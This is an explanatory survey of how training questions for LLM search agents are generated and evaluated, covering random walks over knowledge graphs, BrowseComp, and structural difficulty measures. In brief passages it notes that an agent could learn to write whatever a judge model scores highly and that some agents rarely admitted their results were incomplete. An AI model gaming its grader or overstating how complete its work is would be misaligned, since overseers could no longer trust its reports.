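# Synthesizing Hard Multi-Hop Search Questions to Train Search Agents

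## Search agents and the questions that train them

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly querying a search tool and reading the results. OpenAI, Google and other companies began offering such agents around the start of 2025, under names like Deep Research, and research groups have since built many open ones. Any capable language model can use a search tool if its instructions describe one, but it searches better after further training. That training requires questions, often thousands, that have known answers and are hard enough that the model has to search at length. People write such questions slowly, and Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, call human annotation prohibitively expensive for this purpose because the searches involved are long and complex. Software now generates most of the questions, and how it should do this has become a research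 subject.

### The loop

One question from Xu and colleagues asks for the date of the first event that grew into a national book fair. It does not name the fair, and it describes the fair's pioneer only as someone who set up a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War. The agent therefore has to identify the fair before it can look up the date, which is February 21, 1972. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because its intended solution takes several linked lookups, or hops, each leading from a known entity or fact to another.

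An agent might begin with a "thought", a short passage of reasoning, that identifies the publishing house as the most specific clue. It then makes a search call (one use of a search or page-reading tool) with a query about publishers founded in Kolkata in 1971. Suppose the results mention a house called Muktodhara. The agent picks out that name in its next thought, and its second query, about the book fair the house's founder started, leads to the Ekushey Book Fair. A third query, about the fair's origins, turns up a book sale on February 21, 1972. The agent may search once more to confirm the date before answering. Xu and colleagues' own agent needed four searches.

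This alternation of reasoning and tool use goes by the name ReAct, and most search agents follow it. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, an early open attempt to match the commercial agents, write the record of one attempt as

H = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T)

where τ is a thought, a is an action (a search call or the final answer) and o is an observation, the text that the tool returns. The whole record is a trajectory. The model produces each new thought and action from everything recorded so far, so a long search gradually fills the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once.

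Search agents' tools differ between projects. WebSailor's agent can search the web or visit a page. A search returns ten results per query, with titles, snippets and URLs, and a visit returns a summary of the page tailored to a goal the agent specifies. Xu and colleagues instead have their agent search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and it gets three passages per search. They chose a fixed collection partly because training against live web tools is expensive and hard for other groups to reproduce.

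### Two ways of using a question

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts each question, and the developers keep the attempts whose final answer matches the reference answer, which has no other use in SFT. The student model then learns to reproduce the thoughts and actions in those attempts, token by token.

Li and colleagues also discarded trajectories longer than 32,000 tokens and kept only those with more than five tool calls, because they expected planning to show up in longer searches. They excluded the tools' output from the training signal, since the student has to learn which queries to make and gains nothing from learning to predict web pages. A few dozen steps of the teachers' wordy reasoning could overflow the context window, so Li and colleagues replaced it with a brief justification for each action,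 written by another model. Just over 2,000 examples were enough for this stage.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, or rollouts, and rewards those that end in the correct answer. In group-relative methods, of which GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the best known, the model attempts the same question several times. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group average, then makes the choices in better rollouts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. This doesn't require anyone to label individual queries as good or bad. If every rollout in a group succeeds or every one fails, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so useful questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained. Xu and colleagues find RL attractive in practice because it needs only questions and answers, while SFT also needs complete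 trajectories.

Many projects use both SFT and reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues argue that SFT has to come first on hard questions, because an untrained agent almost never reaches the right answer and so rarely earns a reward. MiroMind's press release about its MiroThinker agents (2026) describes SFT on expert trajectories as the second of four stages and GRPO as the last. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used SFT alone, with the large open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as teacher.

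When a student improves after SFT, some of the gain may come from the questions and some from the teacher's way of searching, and the final score cannot separate the two. RL without a teacher better isolates the effect of the questions, but it is slow because every rollout has to wait for dozens of tool responses.

### Why the answers are short

Both methods have to mark thousands of attempts without a person reading them, which is possible when the answer is a date or a name. The simplest marker is exact match, which compares two strings. It takes almost no computation, but it can reject "21 February 1972" when the reference answer is "February 21, 1972". Many developers therefore use a second language model as a judge, as *WebResearcher* (2025) does. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, and only has to decide whether the two answers agree, so it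 doesn't need to know the subject. Automatic marking is much less reliable for a ten-page report, because the judge would have to weigh coverage and sourcing, and an agent in training might learn to write whatever the judge scores highly.

One drawback of questions with a single short answer is that an agent can stop once it finds that answer, whereas a lawyer looking for precedents wants all of them. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on finding every relevant item in ten document collections from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4% on F1, which falls when an agent misses relevant items or returns irrelevant ones. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even after reviewing less than half of a collection. The results do not link this weakness to training on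 one-answer questions, but such questions give an agent little practice at being thorough.

### HotpotQA and MuSiQue

The first training questions for search agents came from existing datasets. HotpotQA (2018) and MuSiQue (2022) contain many multi-hop questions over Wikipedia. MuSiQue's training set has about 20,000, each requiring two to four hops. Search-R1, a 2025 framework for training search agents with RL, used about 150,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. A single search is usually enough to answer a question from Natural Questions.

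Xu and colleagues measured how much searching these datasets require by giving their questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a search tool. It made 1.3 searches per question on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. An agent trained only on questions like these gets no practice at deciding what to drop when it is on its fifteenth search and has followed a wrong lead.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this shortage, because a model can get a question wrong for reasons unrelated to the length of the search. The same model answered 64.4% of MuSiQue correctly and 74.3% of FRAMES, a small, human-written evaluation set, even though FRAMES took more searches (3.2 on average).

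The older questions also tend to have an obvious search path. An invented example is "In which city was the director of *Casablanca* born?" The first query follows from the wording (who directed the film), and the second follows from the first result (where Michael Curtiz was born). Li and colleagues estimate that standard multi-hop questions typically take one or two rounds of the search loop and little strategy.

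Another fault of the *Casablanca* question is that a large language model can answer "Budapest" without searching. Training data commonly includes Wikipedia, so the model has already memorized many of the facts behind these datasets. Under RL, a model that recalls the answer gets the same reward as one that looks it up.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI released the BrowseComp benchmark in April 2025, and most work on synthetic search questions has since targeted it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography, with short answers that are easy to verify. Human writers worked backwards from a known answer to write each question and made sure that another person could not solve it within ten minutes.

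The questions are hard because there is no obvious place to start. A typical question describes its target through several loose clues that each fit many candidates, and the agent has to choose a clue, gather candidates and rule out the wrong ones. Li and colleagues estimate that brute force could take thousands of tool calls, far more than a context window can hold.

A judge model marks the answers, and the score is the percentage correct. *DAGent* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions for *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a variant that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. These instructions follow the benchmark's own grader. The judge first extracts a final answer from the response, or records "None" if there isn't one. It then checks only for meaningful differences between that answer and the reference, allowing a small margin of error on numbers.

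Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. Wizwand's *Information-seeking on BrowseComp*, a compiled list that does not date the runs, gives 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 49.7% for its o3 model, both from early 2025. Open agents were close to zero when Li and colleagues wrote that summer. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9% in December 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% in February 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro at 90.1% in April and GPT-6 Astra at 91.5% in September. LLM Reference, a similar site, ranks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 92.1%, which the company reported in October 2026. Using several agents together raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from 88.0% to 93.3%, according to R&D World (2026). Small open models have also improved. AREX-2, which has 27 billion parameters and freely available weights, scored 84.0% in its developers' own test.

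Differences of a point or two between these systems mean little. The developers report most of the scores themselves, and they allow their agents different budgets and different ways of clearing a full context window. Changing only the clearing method raised the score of one Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 69.0% to 78.6% in Steel.dev's list.

A more serious doubt is how much of the score reflects searching. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu gave BrowseComp to eleven models with no tools, and MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions. When the researchers restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the answers, the same model fell to 8.0%. They interpreted the drop as a sign that search pulls agents away from correct hunches. But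 a careful agent arguably ought to distrust a hunch it cannot confirm, so the drop may not be a fault. The 44.5% is a clearer problem. Either the underlying facts or the questions themselves had probably entered the training data, and a benchmark that was hard to answer from memory in 2025 had become much easier to answer that way.

### What a training question needs

The history of these datasets suggests that a new question should have one correct answer that is hard to find, easy to check, not already known to the model, and reachable with the agent's tools.

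Deng and colleagues state the condition of a single answer formally. Let X be the set of candidates and C the set of clues in the question, where each clue c gives c(x) = 1 if candidate x satisfies it and 0 if not. The candidates that survive all the clues are

Ans(C) = {x ∈ X : c(x) = 1 for every c ∈ C}

and the question is sound if this set contains the intended answer y* and nothing else. Software that writes a question from facts about y* can easily confirm that y* fits. Confirming that nothing else on the web fits is another matter, and if a second answer exists, RL will punish an agent for finding it. The reference answer can also simply be wrong. One of the two sample questions in *WebSailor* asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, and the printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a mismatch.

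Generated questions can be harder than the ten-minute test for BrowseComp's writers requires. Li and colleagues report that some of theirs took o3 as many as 40 tool calls, and that people could not solve them in two hours. Deng and colleagues stress that an agent may find a quicker route to the answer, so the number of clues or hops in a question is by itself a poor guide to how much searching it will require.

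An easy way to test whether a model already knows the answer is to ask it the question with its tools switched off. The result holds only for that model. A later model may have been trained on more text, so a set of training questions can become outdated, just as a benchmark can.

Whether an agent can solve a question depends on the search tool as well as the question. *BrowseComp-Plus* kept the questions and documents fixed and varied the retriever, the component that picks documents for a query. Better retrievers raised the agents' accuracy and reduced the number of searches they made. A question that gives useful practice with one retriever may therefore be unsolvable with another, and even a skilled agent can't find the answer if the collection lacks a necessary page.

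These requirements conflict. If the book-fair question said "an Indian city" instead of "Kolkata", the publishing house would be harder to find, but the description might also fit a second publisher with a different fair and date.

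## Collecting linked facts by random walk

A program that generates multi-hop questions needs a chain of true, linked facts. A language model can supply these without a source, but some will be made up, and the agent in training can often produce the correct ones without searching. Most generators therefore take their facts from an outside source and use the model mainly to phrase the question. They often pick the facts by a random walk, which starts at an entity, follows one of its links to another entity, and repeats this a few times.

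NVIDIA used such walks to make training data for its Nemotron Super model. Nathawani, in *Search Agent SFT Data*, describes the process and gives this walk as an example:

NVIDIA → Jensen Huang → Oregon State University → Benton County → Thomas Hart Benton

The four links are "chief executive officer", "educated at", "located in" and "named after". A language model can turn the walk into a question by naming only NVIDIA and asking for the person at the end of the walk. The links are chosen at random, but each one is a recorded fact, so the answer is correct as long as those facts are correct.

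### Where the links come from

Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Jensen Huang, educated at, Oregon State University". Researchers call this kind of database a knowledge graph. Its relations have fixed meanings, so a program can identify how two entities are related without processing any text. At each hop, NVIDIA's program queried Wikidata for the neighbors of the current entity. A walk can only use facts that someone has entered, and those facts may be out of date.

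The web's hyperlinks cover many subjects, but a hyperlink shows only that one page mentions another, and a model has to read the page to find out why. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) built an early set of 60,000 questions from linked pages. Its crawler started from the main pages of informative sites, including Wikipedia and GitHub, and followed links to their subpages. GPT-4o then used the collected text to write questions of set types, such as those that require counting or combine two conditions. GPT-4o also decided which facts each question had to connect, because no random walk had determined them.

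An agent can also build its own graph. It searches for a seed entity, reads the results, extracts relations from them, and then searches for one of the new entities. Facts collected this way are as recent as the web, and a search tool can reach them because the agent found them with one. But every link requires at least one search and one model call, and the model may misread a page.

Wu and colleagues used a simple version of this for another 40,000 questions, growing one chain at a time. They took an easy question, searched for an entity in it, and had a model replace the entity's name with a description written from the results. In an invented example, the easy question is "In what year did Michael Curtiz die?" After a search for Curtiz, the model replaces his name with "the director of *Casablanca*", and after a search for *Casablanca*, it replaces the title with "the film that won Best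 Picture at the 1944 Academy Awards". Each round adds a hop, and the answer stays 1962 as long as each description fits only one thing.

These 100,000 questions were still much easier than BrowseComp's. After filtering, Wu and colleagues had about 14,000 trajectories for SFT. Those with short reasoning from GPT-4o averaged 4.6 actions, and those with longer reasoning from a reasoning model averaged 2.3. Their 32-billion-parameter agent, trained with SFT and then RL, scored 3.8% on BrowseComp.

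### DeepDive

Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, ran their random walks on two public collections: KILT, which contains a snapshot of Wikipedia, and AMiner, a database of academic papers and researchers. They treat each as a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of entities and E the set of links between them. Each entity v also has a list of attributes A(v), such as dates, names and locations.

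A walk starts at an entity v₀ and takes between five and nine steps. At entity vᵢ, the program first lists the candidates for the next step,

N(vᵢ) = {u : (vᵢ, u) ∈ E and 4 ≤ d(u) ≤ 8}

where d(u) is the number of links leading out of u. The upper limit keeps out popular entities, which would make the answer too predictable, and the lower limit keeps out entities from which the walk could hardly continue. A language model then reads the path so far and selects the candidate most relevant to it. Lu and colleagues still call this a random walk, although chance has little part in it after the starting point.

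They found that questions built only from the names along a path are much like those in HotpotQA, which a direct search can answer. Their program therefore adds each entity's attributes to the path and uses one attribute of the last entity as the answer. In the NVIDIA example, the answer would be Benton's nickname instead of his name. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the question from the whole path and makes the details vaguer, for instance by turning a date into a range.

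The last step tests each question's difficulty. A strong model with a basic search tool (Lu and colleagues mention GPT-4o) attempts the question four times, and the program discards it if any attempt succeeds. GPT-4o is a low bar, since it scored only 1.9% on BrowseComp with browsing tools. The test also keeps questions whose reference answers are wrong, because the model will fail them every time.

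The finished set had 3,250 questions according to the paper's description of its experiments, but 3,090 according to its introduction. Lu and colleagues set aside 1,016 questions for SFT and 2,234 for RL. The teacher model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced 858 trajectories good enough to imitate.

The student was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that scored 1.3% on BrowseComp with browsing tools. SFT raised its score to 9.5%, and RL then raised it to 15.3% without further help from a teacher. Some of the gain from RL may have come from a small penalty in the reward for repeating similar queries. RL did much less for a nine-billion-parameter model, raising its BrowseComp score from 5.6% to 6.3% while its scores on two of the three other benchmarks fell. Lu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model reasons less well or that it overfitted to the synthetic questions.

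To see how much the questions mattered, Lu and colleagues repeated the training with HotpotQA and tested both versions on 266 BrowseComp questions. The untrained model got 1.9% right, compared with 4.9% after SFT on trajectories for HotpotQA questions and 7.5% after SFT on trajectories for the walk questions. Training on the much easier HotpotQA questions thus produced more than half of the improvement. A likely reason is that the untrained model barely searched, averaging 1.5 tool calls per question, against 20.2 after training on HotpotQA and 32.7 after training on the walk questions.

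In the RL stage, which started from the better SFT model, training on HotpotQA gave a score of 9.2% and training on the walk questions gave 12.0%. That difference is about seven of the 266 questions, which is weak evidence on its own. But training on the walk questions also gave higher scores on the other three benchmarks, in both stages.

Lu and colleagues also tried a slower method that comes closer to building a graph while exploring. Human annotators worked with OpenAI's o3 to explore websites, search for entities they found there, and write questions about them. They then had o3 attempt each question and dropped any that it answered wrongly or that seemed to have several plausible answers. Training on these 3,272 questions with the same recipe gave a score of 22.2% on BrowseComp (20.8% in another passage of the paper). The annotators had taken their topics from BrowseComp, so part of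 the advantage may come from similarity to the test. Still, Lu and colleagues concede that even their hardest synthetic questions are much easier than BrowseComp's.

### Where walks go wrong

Suppose a walk has just reached Jensen Huang. His citizenship links him to the United States, which is a hub, an entity connected to so many others that the next hop could lead almost anywhere. A hub is also a poor endpoint, because an agent can guess it. *DeepDive*'s limit of eight outgoing links excludes hubs altogether. NVIDIA's filters remove only the most abstract endpoints, such as "technology" and "people", and many countries seem to remain. Nathawani prints ten reference answers from a sample of 657, and five of the ten are countries.

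Another link leads from Huang to "human", because Wikidata records what kind of thing each entity is. Such trivial relations quickly take a walk away from its subject. Nathawani's example runs from a chief executive to "human being", civilization, and then the Indus Valley. NVIDIA's program skips categories, templates and lists, which exist mostly to keep Wikidata in order. It also limits walks to between four and eight hops, since shorter ones gave easy questions and longer ones wandered off topic. The filters still missed "Portal:Arithmetic", a Wikipedia navigation page that is one of the ten reference answers. The agent gave that answer after ten searches.

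A walk can drift even when every link is sensible. One NVIDIA walk starts at toothache, passes through smoking, Crohn's disease and five other medical entities, and ends at ibuprofen. A reader could guess ibuprofen from toothache alone. *DeepDive* counters drift by having a model compare each candidate for the next step with the whole path. NVIDIA instead lets the model that writes the question ignore weak links or reject the path.

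Drift also weakens the link between the number of hops and the number of searches a question needs. Nathawani describes hops as directly proportional to the tool calls needed, but in one of the sample trajectories, the agent needs only two searches to answer a question built from an eight-hop walk from the element lawrencium to an astronomical coordinate system.

Facts also go out of date. If Huang left NVIDIA, the same question would lead to a different university and probably a different county. One question with an outdated answer asked which country U.S. Steel's owner is headquartered in. The answer from Wikidata was the United States, but the Japanese company Nippon Steel has bought U.S. Steel, so an agent that searched well and answered "Japan" got no credit. NVIDIA's only remedy so far is to look for a more frequently updated database.

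A question built from a sound walk can also be too easy because of its wording. NVIDIA's first draft of the Huang question lists the steps: find the chief executive, then his university, then its county, then the senator the county is named after. Nathawani calls this breadcrumbing, since the agent only has to follow instructions. A second pass rewrites the draft in one or two sentences, which may not include a step-by-step plan. The rewritten Huang question is more compact, but it still states every relation in reverse order, from the senator to the company. It also includes the first word of the answer, "Old Bullion".

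Most of NVIDIA's 50,000 walks never became training data. Of these, 37,000 passed the filters and gave 24,000 usable questions and about 7,000 trajectories. MiniMax-M2, which attempted the questions, matched the reference answer in only 27.5% of the 657 unfiltered attempts that Nathawani checked. Some misses were the model's own errors, while others came from outdated facts or questions with several valid answers.

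It is unclear how many wrong answers the later checks removed from the surviving trajectories, which Nathawani describes as verified, because the number of attempts that reached any final answer (6,974) is almost the size of the finished set. Nemotron Super went from 0% to 31.28% on BrowseComp after SFT on this data and RL on other data, so the gain is weak evidence for the effect of the walks alone.

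### K2-Horizon

Unlike Wikidata's relations, hyperlinks have no labels to show how two entities are related. A Wikipedia article on Huang might link to a magazine only because the magazine once put him on a list, or because a sentence mentions it in passing. A model that sees only the two names may make up a relation between them. In *K2-Horizon*, a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the K2 Team (2026) addresses this by requiring a quotation for every link.

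Their program builds a graph from the links between articles in a local copy of Wikipedia and walks through it. For each hop, it opens the article the link comes from, finds the passage that mentions the next entity, and extracts the relation and a supporting quotation. If any link in a chain has no such passage, the program discards the whole chain. This is stricter than *DeepDive*, where a model judges whether the next entity is relevant but does not have to show what connects it to the last one.

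The K2 Team also treat hubs in the opposite way. Their walks favor entities with more links than the current one, so they tend to move from obscure entities to well-known ones. The question follows the walk in reverse, so its answer is the obscure entity where the walk began.

For example, a walk might go from a little-known footbridge to the engineer who designed it, then to the university where she taught, and finally to Glasgow. The question would reverse this order and ask for a bridge designed by an engineer who taught at a university in Glasgow. Naming Glasgow gives the agent a starting point without revealing the answer. If the question followed the walk's order, the answer would be Glasgow, which is much easier to guess than the bridge. Walks over Wikidata have the same problem because relations such as "located in" lead from specific things to general ones, which may explain why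 so many of NVIDIA's answers are countries.

Reversing a chain can make it ambiguous, however, because a designer may have several bridges even though each bridge usually has one main designer. The program therefore lists every entity that fits the last relation. If several fit, it adds attributes that only the intended answer has among them. Each attribute must also be common enough elsewhere that it doesn't identify the answer by itself. For the footbridge, a suitable attribute might be a wooden deck.

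As the K2 Team describe it, this check covers only the last relation. Many engineers have taught at Glasgow's universities, so another engineer could lead to another bridge with a wooden deck.

In the basic form of a question, each hidden entity is described only by its relation to the one before. The agent cannot look for the engineer until it has found the university, so it has to take the hops in order. NVIDIA's rewriting step is meant to remove this kind of sequence. A fixed order makes it harder to skip a hop, but it also removes the need to decide where to start, and that decision is much of what makes BrowseComp difficult. The K2 Team add back some of that difficulty by replacing the names of intermediate entities with descriptions drawn from the entities' own articles. They produce questions at five levels, from two hops with no such descriptions to six hops with four, and make more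 questions at the harder levels.

The final test is more demanding than *DeepDive*'s. A strong model without tools must fail all eight attempts. An agent with the search tool must then succeed in at least one of eight attempts, which removes most unsolvable questions. The agent's success rate over the first four attempts must also stay below a ceiling set for that level.

The agent in this test uses the same search tool and the same copy of Wikipedia that the model in training will use later. This also largely prevents problems with outdated facts. Even if the copy is old, the question and the evidence both come from it, so an agent that reads carefully arrives at the expected answer. However, the model never practices on the live web, where pages change and contradict one another.

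### OpenSeeker

*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also uses hyperlinks, but without a random walk. It picks a random page from about 77 gigabytes of English and Chinese web text and adds some of the pages it links to directly. A model identifies the starting page's main subject, which becomes the answer, and extracts related entities from all the pages. The subject and entities form a small graph, which may have branches. A model then writes a question that requires following several of the graph's links, and further steps replace the entities with vague descriptions.

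Every page in the graph is one click from the starting page, so the material is unlikely to drift as far as from toothache to Behçet's disease. Extraction also removes irrelevant text from the pages and may remove links that state no fact. But adding more pages widens the graph without extending it further from the starting page. An agent can still find the answer early in a search when a question has many linked clues, a problem that researchers have since measured in OpenSeeker's questions.

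Du and colleagues check each question twice with the same strong model, which must fail when it answers from memory and succeed when it is given the contents of the graph. The second test is meant to show that the chain of reasoning holds. It takes far less work than providing a quotation for every link, but it is weaker evidence. Because everything in the graph relates to the answer, a model might name the central subject without following the chain, and a false link could go unnoticed. The check also doesn't show that an agent could find the same pages with a search tool.

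The questions lead to long searches, with an open model averaging about 46 tool calls on them in both English and Chinese. Du and colleagues then trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on 11,700 trajectories, using SFT alone, and it scored 29.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. They compare this with the 15.3% that *DeepDive* reached with both SFT and RL.

The comparison involves several differences at once. OpenSeeker started from a newer model and imitated more than ten times as many trajectories. Its teacher also worked from summaries of earlier search results, while the student learned to make the same decisions from the full, cluttered text. A closer match is an agent of the same size, also trained by SFT, that learned from 10,000 samples of WebSailor-V2, the successor to *WebSailor*. It scored 24.5%, and OpenSeeker's five-point lead over it amounts to ten of the 200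 questions.

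## The structure of a question: chains, trees and cycles

A generator can set the exact number of hops in a question by choosing how far to walk, but that number is a poor guide to difficulty. NVIDIA's eight-hop question about lawrencium took its agent only two searches. Some hops have many more possible answers than others. For example, a company has one chief executive, while a city is the birthplace of thousands of people. A single page may also cover several hops, so an agent can read them all at once, and other hops may lead to facts the agent never needs.

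A hop count also leaves out how the facts connect. Suppose the answer is a bridge and the question contains three facts. In a chain, each fact leads to the next: "Which bridge is the work of an engineer who studied under the founder of a Glasgow drawing school?" An agent can start with the Glasgow school and follow the facts in order. In a tree, separate branches meet at the answer: "Which bridge opened in 1931 and is the work of an engineer who taught in Glasgow?" The agent can follow each branch separately and compare the results. In a cycle, the facts form a loop: "Which bridge is the work of an engineer who married the mayor who opened it?" The bridge, the engineer and the mayor each have to match the other two, so the agent can't confirm any one of them before the others.

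Researchers have proposed several ways to describe such differences. They have less often checked whether the descriptions predict when an agent fails.

### Describing a question with sets

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, write a question as a formula for the set of its answers. The basic unit takes a relation R and a set V, and returns everything that has that relation to a member of V:

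R(V) = {u : (u, v) ∈ R or (v, u) ∈ R for some v ∈ V}

If R is "born in", then R({1975}) is the set of people born in 1975. A union of such sets expresses a loose condition, such as playing for a team in 2004 or 2005. An intersection expresses conditions that must all hold. V can itself be the answer to a smaller question, so a whole question has the form

T = R₁(T₁) ∩ R₂(T₂) ∩ … ∩ R_k(T_k)

where each Tᵢ is either a set of named things or another formula of the same kind. In the tree question about the bridge, T₁ is {1931} and T₂ is the set of engineers who taught in Glasgow.

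A well-formed formula can still express a poor question. One example in *WebShaper* asks for players "born in 90s" who appeared in the 2004–05 season for an East German football team founded in 1966. Players born in the 1990s would have been about 14 or younger that season. In the formula, "90s" covers every year from 1900 to 1999, so the clue excludes almost nobody.

The notation lets a program control where it adds a fact. Tao and colleagues started with about 18,000 simple questions from random walks through Wikipedia and had an agent, the Expander, lengthen them with facts from the web. They identify two ways this can go wrong. If the Expander attaches facts at random, it may connect two things the question already names, as in "Dynamo Berlin is a football club based in Berlin", which makes the question longer but no harder. If it extends a single chain, a named clue may stay right next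 to the answer, and an agent can guess the answer from that clue and ignore the rest.

Their alternative works in layers. The Expander replaces each named thing at the outer edge of the question with facts that describe it. In the bridge question, "Glasgow" might become "the city that hosted the 1938 Empire Exhibition", and "1931" "the year the Empire State Building opened". The answer is the same bridge, but both clues are now one step further from it.

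The weak point is the check on each replacement. A model confirms that the new description is of the right type of thing, such as a city, and rejects the description if it can name the city from memory. The model does not confirm that only Glasgow fits, so every new layer can introduce a second valid answer.

To test the layered structure, Tao and colleagues used the same Expander to make another set of questions, growing each one as a sequence. They trained three open models on each set by SFT, and the layered questions produced the better agent every time. This is evidence that the layered questions are better for training, but they may not be harder, since an agent might learn more from a set of questions without failing on it more often.

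*WebShaper* also compared its questions with the chain-grown ones from *WebDancer*, using SFT on 5,000 examples from each set. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the three models scored 3.8, 1.0 and 7.7 points higher when trained on the layered questions. The scores suggest that the test was the 103-question version several of these projects use, in which case the differences amount to four, one and eight questions. The share of questions that took more than three searches was three to four times as high in the *WebShaper* set as in the *WebDancer* set. The number of searches is closer to a measure of difficulty, but the two sets differ in more than shape, so shape alone may not explain the gap.

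### A tree of nested clues

Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, describe a similar structure from the builder's side. Their dataset, InfoSeek, starts each question from a tree with the answer at its root. Every other point in the tree, or vertex, is an entity or a simple fact that helps to identify the vertex above it. If x is a question with clues c₁ to c_k and sub-questions y₁ to y_m, they define its answer as

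H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(c_k) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(y_m)

where S(c) is the set of entities that satisfy clue c. With no sub-questions, this reduces to a flat list of conditions. Their example is someone who was born in London, graduated from Cambridge and received a Princeton doctorate in 1938, which leaves only Alan Turing. With one sub-question at each level it reduces to a chain. Taken literally, the formula would intersect a set of bridges with a set of engineers and find nothing in common. Tao and colleagues avoid this by passing the engineers through a relation such as "designed by" first.

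Two models, a planner and a browser, build the tree from web pages and Wikipedia. The planner picks the vertex to work on. The browser reads that vertex's page and adds either several claims that together identify the entity or a linked entity one level deeper. The 52,138 finished questions cost $571.80, or about a cent each.

Xia and colleagues name two faults a tree can have. A question is underdetermined if its clues fit more than one answer. To catch such questions, they give Gemini 2.5 Flash the source pages mixed with irrelevant ones, and drop the question if the model finds several answers or the wrong one. A question is overdetermined if one or a few of its clues are enough to identify the answer, which lets the agent skip the rest of the tree.

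Their rule against overdetermined questions forbids any clue's set of candidates from containing another's. This excludes a clue that fits only the true answer, because the answer is in every clue's set and that clue's set would therefore lie inside all the others. The rule still allows two clues that together identify the answer, and such pairs may be common in a tree with five clues. A model also has to judge whether the rule holds, since nobody can list every candidate for a clue such as "born in London".

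As evidence that they control difficulty, Xia and colleagues report how often Qwen2.5-72B fails on trees of different sizes when it reasons step by step without a search tool. It failed on 88.1% of questions with three vertices, 91.7% with four, 91.0% with five, 92.6% with six and 94.1% with seven or more, though the last group contains only 269 questions. The failure rate was only slightly higher on large trees. Because the model had to work from memory, the results do not show whether larger trees are harder for an agent that can search.

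The training results also don't separate the effect of the tree structure from that of the questions' other properties. An agent with three billion parameters, trained on InfoSeek with SFT and then RL, scored 16.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and made about eight searches per question. The same base model scored 3.0% with 1.4 searches per question after training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. That second version appears to have had only RL, so SFT may account for some of the difference.

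### Cycles and treewidth

In a tree-shaped question, a solver can finish one branch and keep only the result. Chu, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *REDSearcher* that harder questions should prevent this, and they use treewidth to measure how far a question does so. Treewidth is roughly one less than the largest number of unknowns a solver must consider together, if it works through the question in the order that keeps that number smallest.

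The exact definition of treewidth groups the entities in the question's graph into overlapping sets, called bags, and joins the bags into a tree. Every entity must be in at least one bag, and any two linked entities must appear together in at least one. The bags that contain a given entity must also be connected in the tree, so that a solver never has to return to an entity it has already dropped. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. Subtracting one gives chains and trees a treewidth of 1.

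Suppose a question involves six unknown people, each of whom taught the next, and there are 100 candidates for each. A program can solve this by comparing only two neighboring people at a time. It checks the 100 × 100 combinations of the first two people, keeps each candidate for the second person who was taught by a candidate for the first, then does the same for the second and third, and so on down the chain. The five pairs need 50,000 checks, whereas trying every combination of six people would need 100⁶, or a trillion.

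If the question also says that the sixth person married the first, the row of people becomes a ring. The program now has to keep track of the first person after checking the first pair, because the marriage has to match at the end. It therefore checks people in threes: the first, second and third, then the first, third and fourth, and so on around the ring. This raises the treewidth from 1 to 2, and each group of three has a million combinations.

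The general cost is on the order of

N · d^(k+1)

where N is the number of steps, d the number of candidates at each step and k the treewidth. Counting one step for each of the six people gives 6 × 100² = 60,000 checks for the row and 6 × 100³ = 6,000,000 for the ring. These are slightly more than the exact counts because the formula ignores what happens at the ends.

This is a worst-case bound for a program that solves constraints by going through candidates, not an estimate of search calls. A single search can rule out thousands of candidates, and an agent that guesses well may only have to confirm the guess. Chu and colleagues' example of a question with treewidth 2 asks for the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his daughter as the main character's daughter. Many people could name *The Godfather Part III* without searching, but a chain through six obscure teachers would be much harder.

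The number of candidates can matter as much as the shape. With 1,000 candidates for each person, the plain row takes 6 × 1,000² = 6,000,000 checks, as many as the ring with 100. A generator could therefore keep the chain and require just as many checks by making the clues vaguer. Entities named in the question also complicate the measure, because each has only one candidate. The drawings that illustrate treewidth in *REDSearcher* include these entities in the graph, so the treewidth may overstate how many things are uncertain.

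### How scattered the evidence is

An encyclopedia article about *The Godfather Part III* is likely to contain the year, the director, his daughter and her role. An agent that opens this one page has closed the cycle without having to compare anything. Chu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, minimum source dispersion, which is the smallest number of documents that together contain all the facts a question needs:

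D = min |S|, over all sets of documents S that cover the question's graph

The film question would have a treewidth of 2 and a dispersion of 1. Chu and colleagues want both numbers to be high, with closely linked facts on separate pages. No one can calculate the exact dispersion over the open web, because an unknown page may contain all the facts. A generator can only make sure that the pages it used are separate.

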